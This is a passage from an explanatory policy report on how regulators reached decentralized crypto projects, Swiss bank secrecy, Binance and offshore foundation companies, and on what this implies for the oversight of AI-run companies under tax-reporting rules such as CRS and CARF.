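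In August 2023, American prosecutors charged two other developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with conspiracy to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Semenov remained abroad, and the Treasury sanctioned him personally. Storm, who lived in Washington State, went on trial in New York in July 2025.

Storm's lawyers argued that he was not transmitting money, as the licensing charge alleged, because users kept control of their own funds. Judge Katherine Polk Failla had ruled before the trial that the statute does not require such control. In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on this charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. He asked Failla to overturn the conviction. Prosecutors could retry him on the undecided charges because a deadlocked jury does not acquit a defendant.

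Under the Fifth Circuit's ruling, giving up the keys may put developers' code beyond the reach of sanctions. But as the verdict shows, they can still be prosecuted for what they did before, and for continuing to promote the service and maintain its website.

### How much of a business can do without people

In both cases, officials could act against identifiable founders and firms that hosted websites. They had much less success with anonymous token holders and a treasury whose keys were abroad, and they could not stop the code. Kramer Levin thought that blocking the code on the blockchain itself would take a coordinated international effort to censor transactions, and might be impossible in practice. Such an effort would need the cooperation of the people around the world whose computers process Ethereum's transactions. The firm also noted concern that American authorities might one day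 pursue these people for handling payments from sanctioned addresses.

Most businesses cannot run on unchangeable code alone. bZeroX stopped trading and withdrawals several times after reported thefts, which it could do only because it held the keys. A business running on unchangeable code also can't correct a fault, drop a supplier or respond to a new tax. Such code suits a narrow task that never varies, and even then most customers need a website to find it.

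An AI-run company would probably have less protection than Tornado Cash's contracts. Luna, the AI agent that manages Andon Market, runs on a model that its operators can replace and a computer that somebody pays for. An agent could hold the keys to a DAO's treasury, but keys give control, and Orrick relied on control when he ruled that the CFTC could sue Ooki DAO. Token holders who could vote to replace the agent would still look much like partners.

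### Lighter enforcement and the demand for charters

American agencies have brought far fewer cases of this kind since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The CFTC almost stopped bringing new enforcement actions that year, according to Foley & Lardner's *CFTC、並行する暗号資産訴訟で数百万ドルの判決を獲得* (2025). It shifted its focus to fraud, manipulation and direct harm to retail customers, and cut its specialized enforcement task forces from nine to two (Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement* (2026)). All five commissioners serving at the start of 2025 left during the year, and by February 2026 the new chairman, Michael Selig, was the only commissioner. As a lawyer at Willkie, Selig had written about the Ooki case with Giancarlo and others.

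The SEC changed course too. In April 2025 it dropped its case against Dragonchain, a blockchain company. The SEC's *Dragonchain, Inc., Dragonchain Foundation, The Dragon Company, John Joseph Roets* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's new approach to cryptocurrency, not to the merits of the case. In January 2026 the SEC moved to drop a lawsuit against Gemini over a lending programme, partly because customers had got all their cryptocurrency back, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Dismiss Winklevoss’ Gemini Crypto Lending Lawsuit* (2026).

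The Justice Department told prosecutors in April 2025 not to pursue services like Tornado Cash for what their users do. Prosecutors then dropped part of the licensing charge against Storm but still took him to trial. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior official said the department would not bring new licensing charges over software that is truly decentralized and never takes custody of users' money.

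These policies are easy to reverse because the underlying statutes have not changed. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so an administration that took office in January 2029 could still bring cases about conduct in early 2024. Private plaintiffs do not have to wait for a change of policy, because partnership liability comes from state law and any customer who loses money can rely on it.

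A charter is an easy way to address that part of the risk. California's partnership statute does not apply to a group formed under another entity law, so registering as an LLC would normally have exempted Ooki DAO's members from the rule Burns applied. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* presented *Sarcuni* as a reason for DAOs to reconsider whether to form a legal entity.

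The rulings have not led many groups to form Wyoming DAO LLCs, and registrations have barely grown since 2022. Latham & Watkins' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023) observed that the DAO LLC law had proved difficult to put into practice. Other options have grown, including the Marshall Islands and, among large DAOs, Wyoming's DUNA. Andreessen Horowitz had a direct interest in the DUNA. It argued in 2022 that the CFTC could not sue Ooki DAO, became a defendant in the Lido case in 2023, and supported Wyoming's DUNA bill in 2024.

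Registration would not have solved the founders' problem with the CFTC. They had an LLC until August 2021, and the agency held them personally liable for that period because they controlled the company. So a charter mainly attracts groups whose business is lawful and whose members fear an accident or a theft. For the programmers in Toronto, paying Wyoming $100 is better than each risking a debt of $1.7 million. A charter is less useful to a group that wants to avoid regulators. It protects members from customers' claims, but it also gives the CFTC a registered agent to serve with legal papers.

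## How Swiss bank secrecy ended

Undeclared money in Switzerland was easier for foreign governments to reach than Ooki DAO's treasury, because the banks holding it also wanted to do business in Paris and New York. Swiss banks still kept foreign customers' names from foreign tax offices for most of the twentieth century, but handed them over within about ten years of the 2008 financial crisis.

### What the 1934 law protected

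Swiss banks kept their customers' affairs secret by custom long before a federal statute required it. A customer could sue a banker who disclosed them for damages, but the state did not prosecute. Article 47 of the Banking Act of 1934 made such disclosure a crime, punishable by a fine or up to six months in prison, and prosecutors were supposed to act even if the customer did not complain. Köppel notes in *The Implications of the SWIFT Affair for Switzerland* that people often trace Switzerland's fame as a country of bankers to this article.

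The law followed a banking crisis that had led farmers, workers and small savers to demand state supervision of the banks. Bankers would accept inspectors only if the law punished inspectors who leaked. Guex (2000), in *The Origins of the Swiss Banking Secrecy Law*, found little support in the archives for the popular story that Switzerland passed the law to protect Jewish savings from Nazi agents. The managing director of Credit Suisse had asked the government for criminal penalties in January 1932, a year before Hitler took power.

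The other cause was a French raid in October 1932, when the authorities searched the Paris offices of Basler Handelsbank, one of Switzerland's eight leading banks. The papers they seized helped them list more than a thousand suspected tax evaders, including three senators, a dozen generals and two bishops. France froze the bank's French assets and, when the bank refused to open its books in Basel, jailed two of its managers for two months. Guex thinks the bank came close to giving in. After 1934, a Swiss banker in that position could answer that cooperating was a crime in Switzerland.

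The business lasted because it suited both sides. Switzerland offered a strong currency, neutrality and mild taxes, and its banks had advertised their discretion to wealthy French people since before the First World War. Swiss law also treated a failure to declare income as a minor offence, distinct from tax fraud such as forging documents. Switzerland generally helped foreign investigators only with fraud, so they could not usually get information about an ordinary undeclared account. In 1984 about 73% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to relax bank secrecy.

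Bank secrecy also survived a serious American attempt to break it. From 1941 the United States froze at least six billion francs of assets held through Switzerland, equal to almost half of Swiss economic output. After the war the Allies demanded the names of the real owners. Switzerland paid 250 million francs under a settlement and persuaded the Americans to let Swiss officials check who owned the assets. The Americans were mainly looking for German money, which mattered less to them once the Cold War began.

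### Treaties on request, 1998 to 2011

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, began a campaign against tax havens in 1998 and published a list of 35 of them in 2000. Switzerland and Luxembourg, both members, had refused to endorse the campaign, so smaller havens could reasonably ask why they should give up secrecy first. In 2001 the new Bush administration withdrew American support for much of the campaign, which shrank to a request that havens share information. The Marshall Islands held out until 2007. *The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) reports that most havens declined to sign information treaties until the financial crisis.

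In 2005 the European Union tried a tax instead. Under its Savings Directive, a bank in Jersey could withhold part of the interest it paid to a French resident and pass most of that to France without naming the customer. The directive did not cover accounts held by companies, so a customer could avoid it by holding the account through a Panamanian company.

The crisis left rich countries with large deficits. In April 2009 the G20, a group of the largest economies, declared the era of bank secrecy over and threatened sanctions against any haven that did not sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. Within five days, every haven had promised to do so, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300.

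The treaties required much less than that. France could ask Switzerland for information only about a particular taxpayer, and only if it had a well-documented suspicion. Between 2006 and 2010, the United States made 894 requests under its more than 80 treaties. In the same period, a single Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American customers with undeclared accounts. Almost a third of the treaties havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which helped them reach the required 12 without conceding anything.

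Johannesen and Zucman measured what the treaties did to bank deposits. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects figures from banks around the world, gave them confidential quarterly data for 13 havens from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They could see, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks before and after France and Switzerland amended their treaty in August 2009. They compared pairs of countries that had signed a treaty with pairs that had not, using this equation:

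log(deposits) = α + β × treaty + pair effect + quarter effect + error

"Treaty" equals 1 once the two countries can exchange information and 0 before that. The pair effect removes lasting differences between pairs, such as the distance between France and Switzerland, and the quarter effect removes shocks that hit every pair at once, such as the crisis. β measures the extra change in deposits that followed a treaty. For pairs of one haven and one ordinary country, β was −0.116, which means deposits fell by about 11%. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, as the two economists assume, evaders' deposits fell by about 22%.

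Very little of this money seems to have gone home. Deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Each additional treaty a country like France signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with it. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard and its deposits grew by 60%, while Guernsey signed 19 and lost 15%. After France and Switzerland amended their treaty, for example, the wealth manager for Liliane Bettencourt, heir to the L'Oréal fortune, suggested moving $160 million from two undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, according to secret recordings.

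Johannesen and Zucman also checked deposits that banks hold with each other, which play no part in personal tax evasion. These deposits did not change in response to the treaties, so a general decline of the more compliant havens probably does not explain the results. The data leave out shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of foreigners' money in Switzerland. Even so, the study is good evidence that a rule covering only some havens benefits the others. A complete network would have needed about 11,000 treaties, but a haven that had signed its 12 had little reason to sign more.

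### The UBS case

American prosecutors made more progress by threatening UBS, Switzerland's largest bank. In 2007 Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker in Geneva, told them how UBS staff travelled to the United States to serve customers with undeclared accounts. UBS had a big American business that a criminal conviction might have destroyed. It was also financially weak. It lost 19.7 billion francs in 2008, according to FinanceAsia, and the Swiss state rescued it that October.

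UBS settled on 18 February 2009 by entering a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company keeps its promises. The Justice Department announced that UBS would hand over the names of some American customers, stop serving undeclared accounts and pay $780 million. About half of the money was profit from the business, according to figures from the SEC (2009), and the rest was for taxes.

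Under Article 47, the UBS employees who sent the names could have gone to prison. Switzerland's financial regulator protected the employees by ordering the bank to send the names. A Swiss court ruled the order unlawful in January 2010, and the country's supreme court reversed that ruling in 2011, long after the names had reached Washington. The 1934 law could stop a bank from giving in on its own, as Basler Handelsbank nearly had, but it could not stop the government from giving in when it feared that the country's largest bank would collapse.

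The first batch contained only about 250 names. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, sued for details of 52,000 accounts, and in August the two governments agreed on about 4,450. Customers could not know whether their accounts were included. By November about 14,700 Americans had reported their foreign accounts under an amnesty, and the Justice Department had successfully prosecuted six of the UBS customers.

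### FATCA and the cost of refusing

Prosecuting one bank at a time is slow and usually takes an informant. In March 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which took effect in 2014. It directs banks worldwide to find their American customers and report them to the IRS. If a bank does not cooperate, payers in the United States must withhold 30% of certain payments to it, mainly interest and dividends from American investments.

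A made-up bank in Geneva shows why this is hard to resist. The bank holds $200 million in undeclared accounts for Americans and earns 1% a year on it, or $2 million. Its other customers own $3 billion of American bonds that pay 3%, or $90 million a year. The United States does not normally tax foreigners on such interest.

1. The bank refuses to report its American customers.
2. The firm in New York that pays the interest withholds 30%, or $27 million a year. If it failed to, it would owe the tax itself.
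3. The loss falls on customers in Brazil or Italy who owe the IRS nothing. They can avoid it by moving to a bank that reports.
4. The bank tries to collect the interest through a cooperating bank in London. That bank has to withhold the same 30% before passing the money on.
5. The bank sells its American bonds. Its customers still want to send and receive dollars, so it still needs a correspondent account at an American bank, and American prosecutors and regulators can reach that account.

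To keep $2 million in fees, the bank would cost its other customers $27 million a year and probably lose many of them.

Prosecution can cut a bank off from dollar payments, and so can correspondent banks that do not want a customer under indictment. FATCA does not do this by itself. Wegelin, Switzerland's oldest bank, had no branch in the United States and took in American customers who were leaving UBS, apparently believing that US prosecutors could not reach it. In February 2012 prosecutors charged the bank and seized about $16 million from its correspondent account in Connecticut. Wegelin pleaded guilty in January 2013 and closed.

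Banks also needed their own governments' permission to report, since secrecy laws like Article 47 forbade it. Governments gave permission by signing agreements with Washington, which covered 113 countries according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026). Many banks still avoided most of the work by turning Americans away. But no Swiss bank could have turned away all its foreign customers, and those from France and Germany kept their secrecy for the time being.

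### The Common Reporting Standard

European governments wanted the same information about their own residents. Banks were already building systems to find American customers, so they could not easily argue that this was impossible. In 2014 the OECD and the G20 agreed on the Common Reporting Standard. A bank in a participating country must work out where each customer is resident for tax and report foreign residents' balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to its own tax authority every year. That authority sends the data to the customer's country of residence, which does not have to suspect the customer of wrongdoing to receive it.

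About 100 jurisdictions committed in 2014 to begin exchanging financial account data in 2017 or 2018, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025). Luxembourg, Jersey and the Cayman Islands were due to start in 2017, and Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong, Panama and the Marshall Islands in 2018. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of countries to which Switzerland sent data rose from 36 to 83, and the number for the Marshall Islands rose from one to 68. The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) reports that participants exchanged information on more than 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion in 2024.

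The standard has no equivalent of FATCA's 30% tax. Havens joined partly because the G20 and the European Union could blacklist them, and partly because their rivals were joining too. A Swiss bank that reported a German customer no longer had to fear losing that customer to a bank in Luxembourg or Singapore, which would make the same report.

Swiss bank secrecy ended only towards foreign governments. Article 47 is still in force, and the Swiss parliament has lengthened its maximum prison sentence. The article still largely keeps the accounts of Swiss residents from the Swiss tax authorities.

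### How far evasion fell

Offshore wealth did not shrink. Households held about $12 trillion in financial assets abroad in 2022, equal to 12% of world economic output, and the share has stayed around 10% since 2001. But tax authorities can now see much more of it. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimates that evasion has fallen by a factor of about three. Its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) puts the undeclared share at 90% to 95% around 2007 and 27% in 2022.

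The newer figure relies heavily on Denmark, where researchers could compare two independent sets of records. When a Dane transfers money to a foreign account in their own name, that account should appear in the reports from abroad, but in about 30% of cases it did not. The Observatory assumed that the same proportion of wealth goes unreported worldwide, and made three different assumptions about how many owners pay their taxes anyway.

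| Scenario | Evasion on the 30% that banks don't report | Evasion on the 70% that they do | Total untaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | None | 15% |
| Central | 90% | None | 27% |
| High | 100% | 10% | 37% |

Even the high scenario is a large improvement, but other countries may do worse than Denmark, whose tax authority is unusually well equipped to use the data. In a review of the standard's first ten years, also for the Observatory, Parrinello found that havens still report about 40% less wealth than they are estimated to hold.

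Studies of bank deposits support the same conclusion. In 2019 Sebastian Beer, Maria Coelho and Sébastien Leduc of the IMF found that automatic exchange reduced foreigners' deposits in havens by about 25% on average, more than twice the effect Johannesen and Zucman had found for treaties that provided information on request. The effect depends heavily on enforcement by the haven's own regulators, who collect no extra tax when a bank reports a German evader. According to Parrinello, repatriation rose by up to 73% where havens enforced the standard strictly but did not change where they enforced it weakly.

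### Companies, property and the United States

Companies are probably the largest gap in the standard. If a company mainly holds investments, the bank must report the people who control it. The bank does not have to name the owners of an "active" company, which gets less than half of its income from investments and has less than half of its assets in them. The customer states whether the company is active, and the bank is supposed to check. In figures from 16 countries that Parrinello summarizes, companies and other entities held 3% of the accounts but 48% of the wealth, and active entities held about half of that 48%.

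This exemption would cover most AI-run companies. Businesses such as the Andon Market gift shop and the Toronto programmers' app company earn their money from sales, so they would count as active. A foreign bank would still have to identify their owners under anti-money-laundering rules, but would not have to send the names to another country's tax authority. Even when banks must report a company's owners, the data are often poor. Danish and British authorities could match only 60% of the investment-holding entities to their true owners, compared with 82% to 96% of accounts that individuals held directly in the countries that gave figures.

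Another weakness is that the rules let banks leave reporting to funds, trust companies and wealth managers. Leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man show that, for this reason, it did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there. Customers controlled some of these firms, so they were in effect reporting on themselves. Alstadsæter and colleagues illustrate this method with the case of Robert Brockman, a software billionaire whom American prosecutors accused of hiding a fortune from the IRS. Brockman died in 2022, before a trial.

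Some money went into property, which the standard does not cover. About 9% of the money that left the havens between 2013 and 2016, around $45 billion, went into British real estate. In Dubai, foreigners owned $136 billion of property in 2020. Many had ordinary reasons to buy there, but only 66 of 227 owners who were tax residents of Norway had declared their Dubai property. Around 50 countries have agreed to exchange information on real estate, and 75 jurisdictions have committed to exchange information on cryptocurrency accounts, with the first exchanges in 2027, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025).

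The United States has never joined the standard. It receives data on Americans under FATCA and sends less in return, although it has acknowledged in agreements with other governments that the exchange should become equal. When Argentina held a tax amnesty in 2016, 45% of the foreign bank deposits declared were in the United States. Research cited by Alstadsæter and colleagues suggests that some deposits moved there from havens after the standard began. A foreigner could add a layer of secrecy by holding the account through an American company.

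Switzerland still manages about a fifth of the world's offshore wealth, down from almost half before the crisis, while Singapore and Hong Kong have grown. Both also report under the standard, so the growth of Asian fortunes probably explains more of the shift than secrecy does.

### Whether company charters could go the same way

The earlier failures suggest that four conditions were important, though a single success cannot prove which were necessary. Company registration meets these conditions only in part.

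Foreigners' hidden money was concentrated in fairly few large banks, so when prosecutors frightened UBS, they also frightened its competitors. The reporting standard works worst where small trust companies do the reporting. The Marshall Islands' DAO registry depends on a single firm, MIDAO, but Delaware and Wyoming have many registered agents. An agent holds none of a company's money, so if prosecutors closed one, its customers could hire another.

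The United States also controlled access to dollars, which every international bank needed. A company's charter remains valid even if the company can't move dollars, so similar pressure on AI-run companies would have to work through their bank accounts. Regulators could tell banks to refuse any company without a responsible human, wherever it was registered. That would work on a shop like Andon Market, but not on a business that uses only cryptocurrency. Washington would also be in an awkward position, because American states are among the biggest sellers of company charters. In 2009 it was attacking a service that Switzerland sold to American tax evaders, and no American state stood to lose much revenue.

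The 1940s show that a chokepoint achieves little without a lasting motive. The freeze gave Washington more power over Switzerland than it had in 2009, but Washington had no strong reason to keep using that power to help other countries collect taxes. After 2008 governments needed revenue, and voters who had just paid to rescue banks did not want to protect the banks' richest customers. Charters for small groups do not yet cost any treasury much, and Delaware's treasury depends on revenue from company registrations. The people whom AI-run companies might cheat would be scattered, and many would lose too little to organize. A very large fraud could give governments a motive to act within months, as the financial crisis did with bank secrecy.

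Finally, the standard covered nearly all the important havens at about the same time. A depositor who wanted to stay hidden after 2018 needed a country outside the standard with trustworthy banks, and there were few apart from the United States. A founder who wants a company with no human in control needs only one registry that will accept it, and that registry does not have to look after any money. No international rule yet requires a company to have a human in control. FATF could write one, but compliance with its existing standards on ownership is patchy. Parrinello reports that only 57 countries had a central record of beneficial owners in 2024.

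## Binance and the crypto-friendly jurisdictions

A cryptocurrency exchange, where people trade cryptocurrencies online for one another or for ordinary money, can change its legal home without its customers noticing. Swiss banks could not leave Switzerland when the US government threatened them. Binance, the largest exchange, ran its main platform for more than eight years without a licence from any regulator. It pleaded guilty to American charges in 2023, and since January 2026 it has run the platform under licences from Abu Dhabi.

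### From Shanghai to no fixed address

Changpeng Zhao, a Canadian programmer, launched Binance in Shanghai in July 2017. That September China ordered cryptocurrency exchanges to close, and Zhao moved the company to Japan. In March 2018 Japan's financial regulator warned Binance that it was serving residents without registering. Within days the company announced a move to Malta, where the government was preparing laws to attract crypto firms. Malta's prime minister welcomed Binance on Twitter.

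Binance never obtained a Maltese licence. In February 2020 Malta's regulator said that it did not supervise the company, and a few months later Zhao said that Binance's office was wherever he sat. The holding company was based in the Cayman Islands, but in July 2021 the regulator there announced that Binance had no licence to run an exchange from the islands either. The moves caused Binance little disruption because it kept the same website and software and most of its customers.

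Pressure had more effect in the summer of 2021. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority told Binance's British subsidiary to stop all regulated business, and regulators in Italy, Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere issued warnings or filed complaints. Barclays and other firms then blocked customers' payments to the exchange. Until that summer, anyone with an email address could open an account and withdraw up to two bitcoin a day, worth about $70,000 that July. In August Binance began to require proof of identity from every new customer. American prosecutors were already investigating, so the warnings may not have been the only reason for the change, but Binance could not avoid blocked bank payments by moving to another country.

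### The guilty plea of 2023

Binance opened a separate exchange for Americans in 2019 and promised to keep them off its main platform. But according to prosecutors, it helped its biggest American customers stay there, for example by advising them to hide their location. By October 2022 it had made about $1.6 billion in profit from American users. It also matched some of their trades with customers in Iran, which breached US sanctions.

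The U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* reports that Binance pleaded guilty on 21 November 2023. The case covered sanctions violations, failure to register as a money transmitter and breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and resigned as chief executive. Axios' *Binance CEO "CZ" steps down, pleads guilty to U.S. money laundering violations* (2023) put the total settlement at $4.3 billion, about 2.7 times the profit from American users. Binance also agreed to leave the American market and accept outside monitors for up to five years. Zhao later served four months in prison.

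Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and could probably have avoided arrest for years. Instead, he flew to Seattle to plead guilty. Binance might have lost its banks, its largest trading customers and its dealings with the issuers of dollar-linked coins during a long prosecution. The settlement removed that danger, and American Banker's *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines* described the settlement as designed to keep the company operating.

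The case only partly changed how Binance did business. In November 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported that, with the monitors already in place, Binance accounts had received at least $408 million in a year from Huione, a Cambodian group that the US Treasury had accused of laundering money for scammers.

### What Abu Dhabi sold to Binance

Zhao's successor, Richard Teng, once ran the financial regulator of Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a zone with its own courts and commercial law based on English law. In March 2025 MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, invested $2 billion in Binance. ADGM's regulator licensed three Binance companies in December 2025, and they took over the global platform the next month. Al Bayan's *«بينانس» تبني إطاراً تنظيمياً في «سوق أبوظبي»* (2026) describes a structure that now covers securities trading, clearing, custody and issuance.

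Having a home jurisdiction also let Binance seek help from a court. On 29 October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion. *Binance Abu Dhabi mega-injunction ‘one of largest freezing orders ever made’* (Nagraj, 2026) calls it the biggest cryptocurrency theft on record. An Abu Dhabi court granted Binance an order freezing assets, and the company said it had absorbed the loss. The DAO had no way to ask for such an order in 2016.

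Other firms are also getting licensed in Abu Dhabi. CairoScene's *Coinbase Establishes International Tokenisation Hub in Abu Dhabi* reported in August 2026 that Coinbase had won approval there to arrange investment deals and hold tokenised securities for customers. ADGM (2026) counted almost 14,000 active licences of all kinds in the zone. Malta attracted Binance in 2018 by promising easy rules, but exchanges now want a licence that banks and foreign regulators will respect. A zone can offer one only if it supervises the firms it licenses.

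Smaller jurisdictions still compete for crypto business. Emirates 24|7's *Binance gets preliminary approval to establish Asia hub in Bhutan* (2026) reports that Binance won in-principle approval in late November from the central bank of Gelephu, a special zone in Bhutan.

### The Cayman foundation company

DAOs need an entity that can own the website, employ programmers, sign contracts and hold money without giving anyone a claim to the profits, but they rarely need an exchange licence. The Cayman Islands, a British territory, created a popular form of such an entity in its Foundation Companies Act of 2017.

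A Cayman foundation company starts as an ordinary company whose founding document forbids it to pay dividends or distribute its assets to its members. If that document allows, the company can continue without members as long as it has at least one supervisor. The directors run the company, and the supervisor checks that they keep to its purposes and can attend and vote at general meetings. Cayman law expressly provides for a memberless company, whereas Bayern had to argue that American courts would tolerate an LLC without members.

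Three programmers in Toronto could set one up for their DAO in four steps:

1. They register a foundation company whose purpose is to support the DAO's software.
2. They write bylaws that tell the directors to carry out token holders' votes, unless a vote is illegal or would bankrupt the company.
3. They transfer the code, the trademark and part of the treasury to the company.
4. They resign as members, leaving nobody who owns it.

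The company must also have a secretary with a Cayman licence to provide company management services, and its registered office must be at the secretary's address. Its director and supervisor can both be companies rather than humans, though in practice most groups hire professional directors from local firms. Cayman's ownership rules also require the company to identify the individuals who control it or, if there are none, a senior managing official. A founder who wanted a company with no human in control would therefore have to find a licensed secretary willing to serve it. This is a weaker safeguard than a legal ban because many firms compete for this work, although each could lose its licence.

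Token holders get less power from this arrangement than they may expect. In March 2023 the Arbitrum Foundation, a Cayman foundation company, asked Arbitrum token holders to approve a package that gave it 750 million tokens, worth about $1 billion. When the vote turned against the package, the foundation disclosed that it had already lent out 40 million tokens and sold 10 million, and it described the vote as ratifying a decision already made. After protests, it promised not to use the rest until holders had approved a budget. Directors owe their duties to the company, so holders can enforce a vote in court only if the company's documents give them that right.

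Cayman Finance, the territory's industry association, counted more than 1,300 foundation companies at the end of 2024, 70% more than a year earlier. Over 400 more had registered by late 2025. Some foundation companies manage family wealth, so the number serving DAOs must be lower. Even so, the Cayman form has attracted more registrations than Wyoming's or the Marshall Islands' DAO LLCs, although it usually costs thousands of dollars a year in professional fees.

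Groups often combine it with entities from elsewhere, such as a British Virgin Islands subsidiary that issues the tokens.

| Place | Usual form | Owner | Local requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | Foundation company | None, once its members leave | Licensed secretary |
| Switzerland | Foundation | None | A resident who can sign for it, and a state supervisor |
| British Virgin Islands | Ordinary company | Shareholders, often a foundation elsewhere | Registered agent |
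| Abu Dhabi (ADGM) | Blockchain foundation | None | Registered office in the zone |

The Ethereum Foundation, set up in 2014, made the Swiss foundation well known as a legal form. A Swiss supervisor checks every year that a foundation is spending its money on its stated purpose, which protects donors but makes foundations slow to adapt.

### How the grey list works

Malta, the Cayman Islands and the UAE have all been on FATF's list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", or grey list. FATF usually lists a country after it does poorly in an evaluation of its money laundering controls and then fails to fix enough of the problems within about a year. The country's government agrees to an action plan with deadlines. When FATF judges the plan substantially complete, inspectors visit to check whether the changes are real, and a plenary meeting can then take the country off the list.

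FATF (2026) states that it does not ask banks to apply extra checks to listed countries, and that its standards do not call for cutting off whole classes of customers. Banks often react to a listing anyway. European banks must apply extra checks to business with countries on the European Union's own high-risk list, which largely follows FATF's. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP in a sample of developing and emerging economies. Richer financial centres may suffer less. None of the three stayed listed for much more than two and a half years.

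| Place | Listed | Removed | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | June 2021 | June 2022 | Penalties for false ownership records, and more use of financial intelligence against tax crime |
| Cayman Islands | February 2021 | October 2023 | Stronger penalties for firms and for missing ownership records, and more money-laundering prosecutions |
| UAE | March 2022 | February 2024 | More investigations, penalties and requests for help from foreign authorities |

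The Cayman Islands was able to keep its foundation company and its lack of income tax, and Malta and the UAE could keep licensing crypto firms. FATF wanted officials to know who owned or controlled a company and to punish people who hid this. It would have to change its standards to forbid companies with no human in control before it could use its grey list against them.

The British Virgin Islands was still on the FATF list in June 2026. That month, FATF removed Algeria and Namibia after successful inspections and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

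FATF has applied its crypto standards more slowly. *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)* (FATF, 2026) covers firms formed in one jurisdiction that serve customers in another, as Binance did for years. According to The Asset's summary of the report, 46% of jurisdictions require a licence or registration based on a firm's activity, regardless of its location. Such rules leave a firm little to gain from moving. FATF's Travel Rule also requires exchanges to send the names of the payer and recipient with a transfer. FATF found that 83% of surveyed jurisdictions had passed laws for the rule by 2026, up from 73% a year earlier.

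### The Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework

The Common Reporting Standard, which ended Swiss bank secrecy towards foreign tax authorities, was written for banks and covered little cryptocurrency. In June 2023 the OECD published a companion standard, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF). The OECD's *Delivering Tax Transparency to Crypto-Assets* (2024) explains that crypto firms may have no headquarters and can change jurisdiction quickly and without anyone noticing, a description that fits the early Binance well.

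CARF applies to any person or company that carries out crypto trades for customers as a business, whether as a dealer or broker or by running a trading platform. Every year the firm must report each foreign customer's identity and tax residence, along with the customer's total purchases, sales, swaps and transfers of each cryptocurrency. It must separately report retail payments above $50,000 that it handles for the customer. The firm's tax authority passes the data to the customer's country of residence.

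The firm reports to the country with which it has the strongest link, in this order:

1. where it is resident for tax,
2. where it was incorporated,
3. where its managers run it,
4. where it has a regular place of business.

Having customers in a country does not by itself link a firm to that country for reporting. The OECD's *Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2025), a set of official answers, confirms that a customer base in a country is not a regular place of business there. A firm could therefore serve French customers from a country outside CARF and owe France no report under the OECD's rules. The European Union has closed this gap for its own residents. According to S&P Global (2025), its version also covers foreign brokers with customers in the Union and requires brokers in the Union to freeze the accounts of customers who do not certify their tax residence.

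By December 2025, 75 jurisdictions had committed to the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), including "the vast majority" of crypto centres, according to an OECD statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Reporting Rules Committed to by 75 Countries, OECD Says* (2025). The OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)* (2025) lists the Cayman Islands in the first group, due to start exchanging data in 2027, while the British Virgin Islands and the UAE had chosen 2028. The Marshall Islands and Bhutan were not among the committed jurisdictions or the six that the OECD was pressing to join.

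The same list had Switzerland, Canada and Mexico starting in 2027, but those dates have already slipped. Sumsub (2026), a firm that sells identity checks, now puts Canada and Mexico in the 2028 group. Faridi (2026) reports in *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting* that Switzerland approved 57 partner jurisdictions in November and will send them data from 2028.

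### What self-held wallets leave out

Anyone can hold cryptocurrency in a wallet they control, without an account at any firm. Suppose one of the Toronto programmers buys $30,000 of ether in 2027 from an exchange in Abu Dhabi and moves half of it to such a wallet. In 2028 the Canadian tax office should learn about the purchase and about the $15,000 transfer to an address the exchange did not recognize. If the programmer then pays a freelancer from the wallet, no firm has to report the payment.

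Platforms run by smart contracts are another gap. In principle, CARF covers anyone with enough control or influence over a platform to collect the data, but the OECD lets countries put off applying this test to decentralized platforms until it issues more guidance. The test may not apply to anyone when nobody can change the code, as with Tornado Cash's main contracts.

The Block's *Chainalysis says global crypto taxable activity topped $457 billion in 2025* (2026) reports an estimate by Chainalysis, which sells blockchain-tracing software to governments, that only 14% of the taxable activity it found on six major blockchains, or about $64 billion, fell under CARF. The rest was trading on decentralized exchanges, direct transfers between people, payments and income earned on the blockchain. The 14% probably understates CARF's reach, because exchanges record most of their customers' trades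 on their own books and not on a blockchain. But a DAO that keeps its treasury in its own wallet, or an AI agent that pays its suppliers in tokens, would mostly operate in the other 86%.
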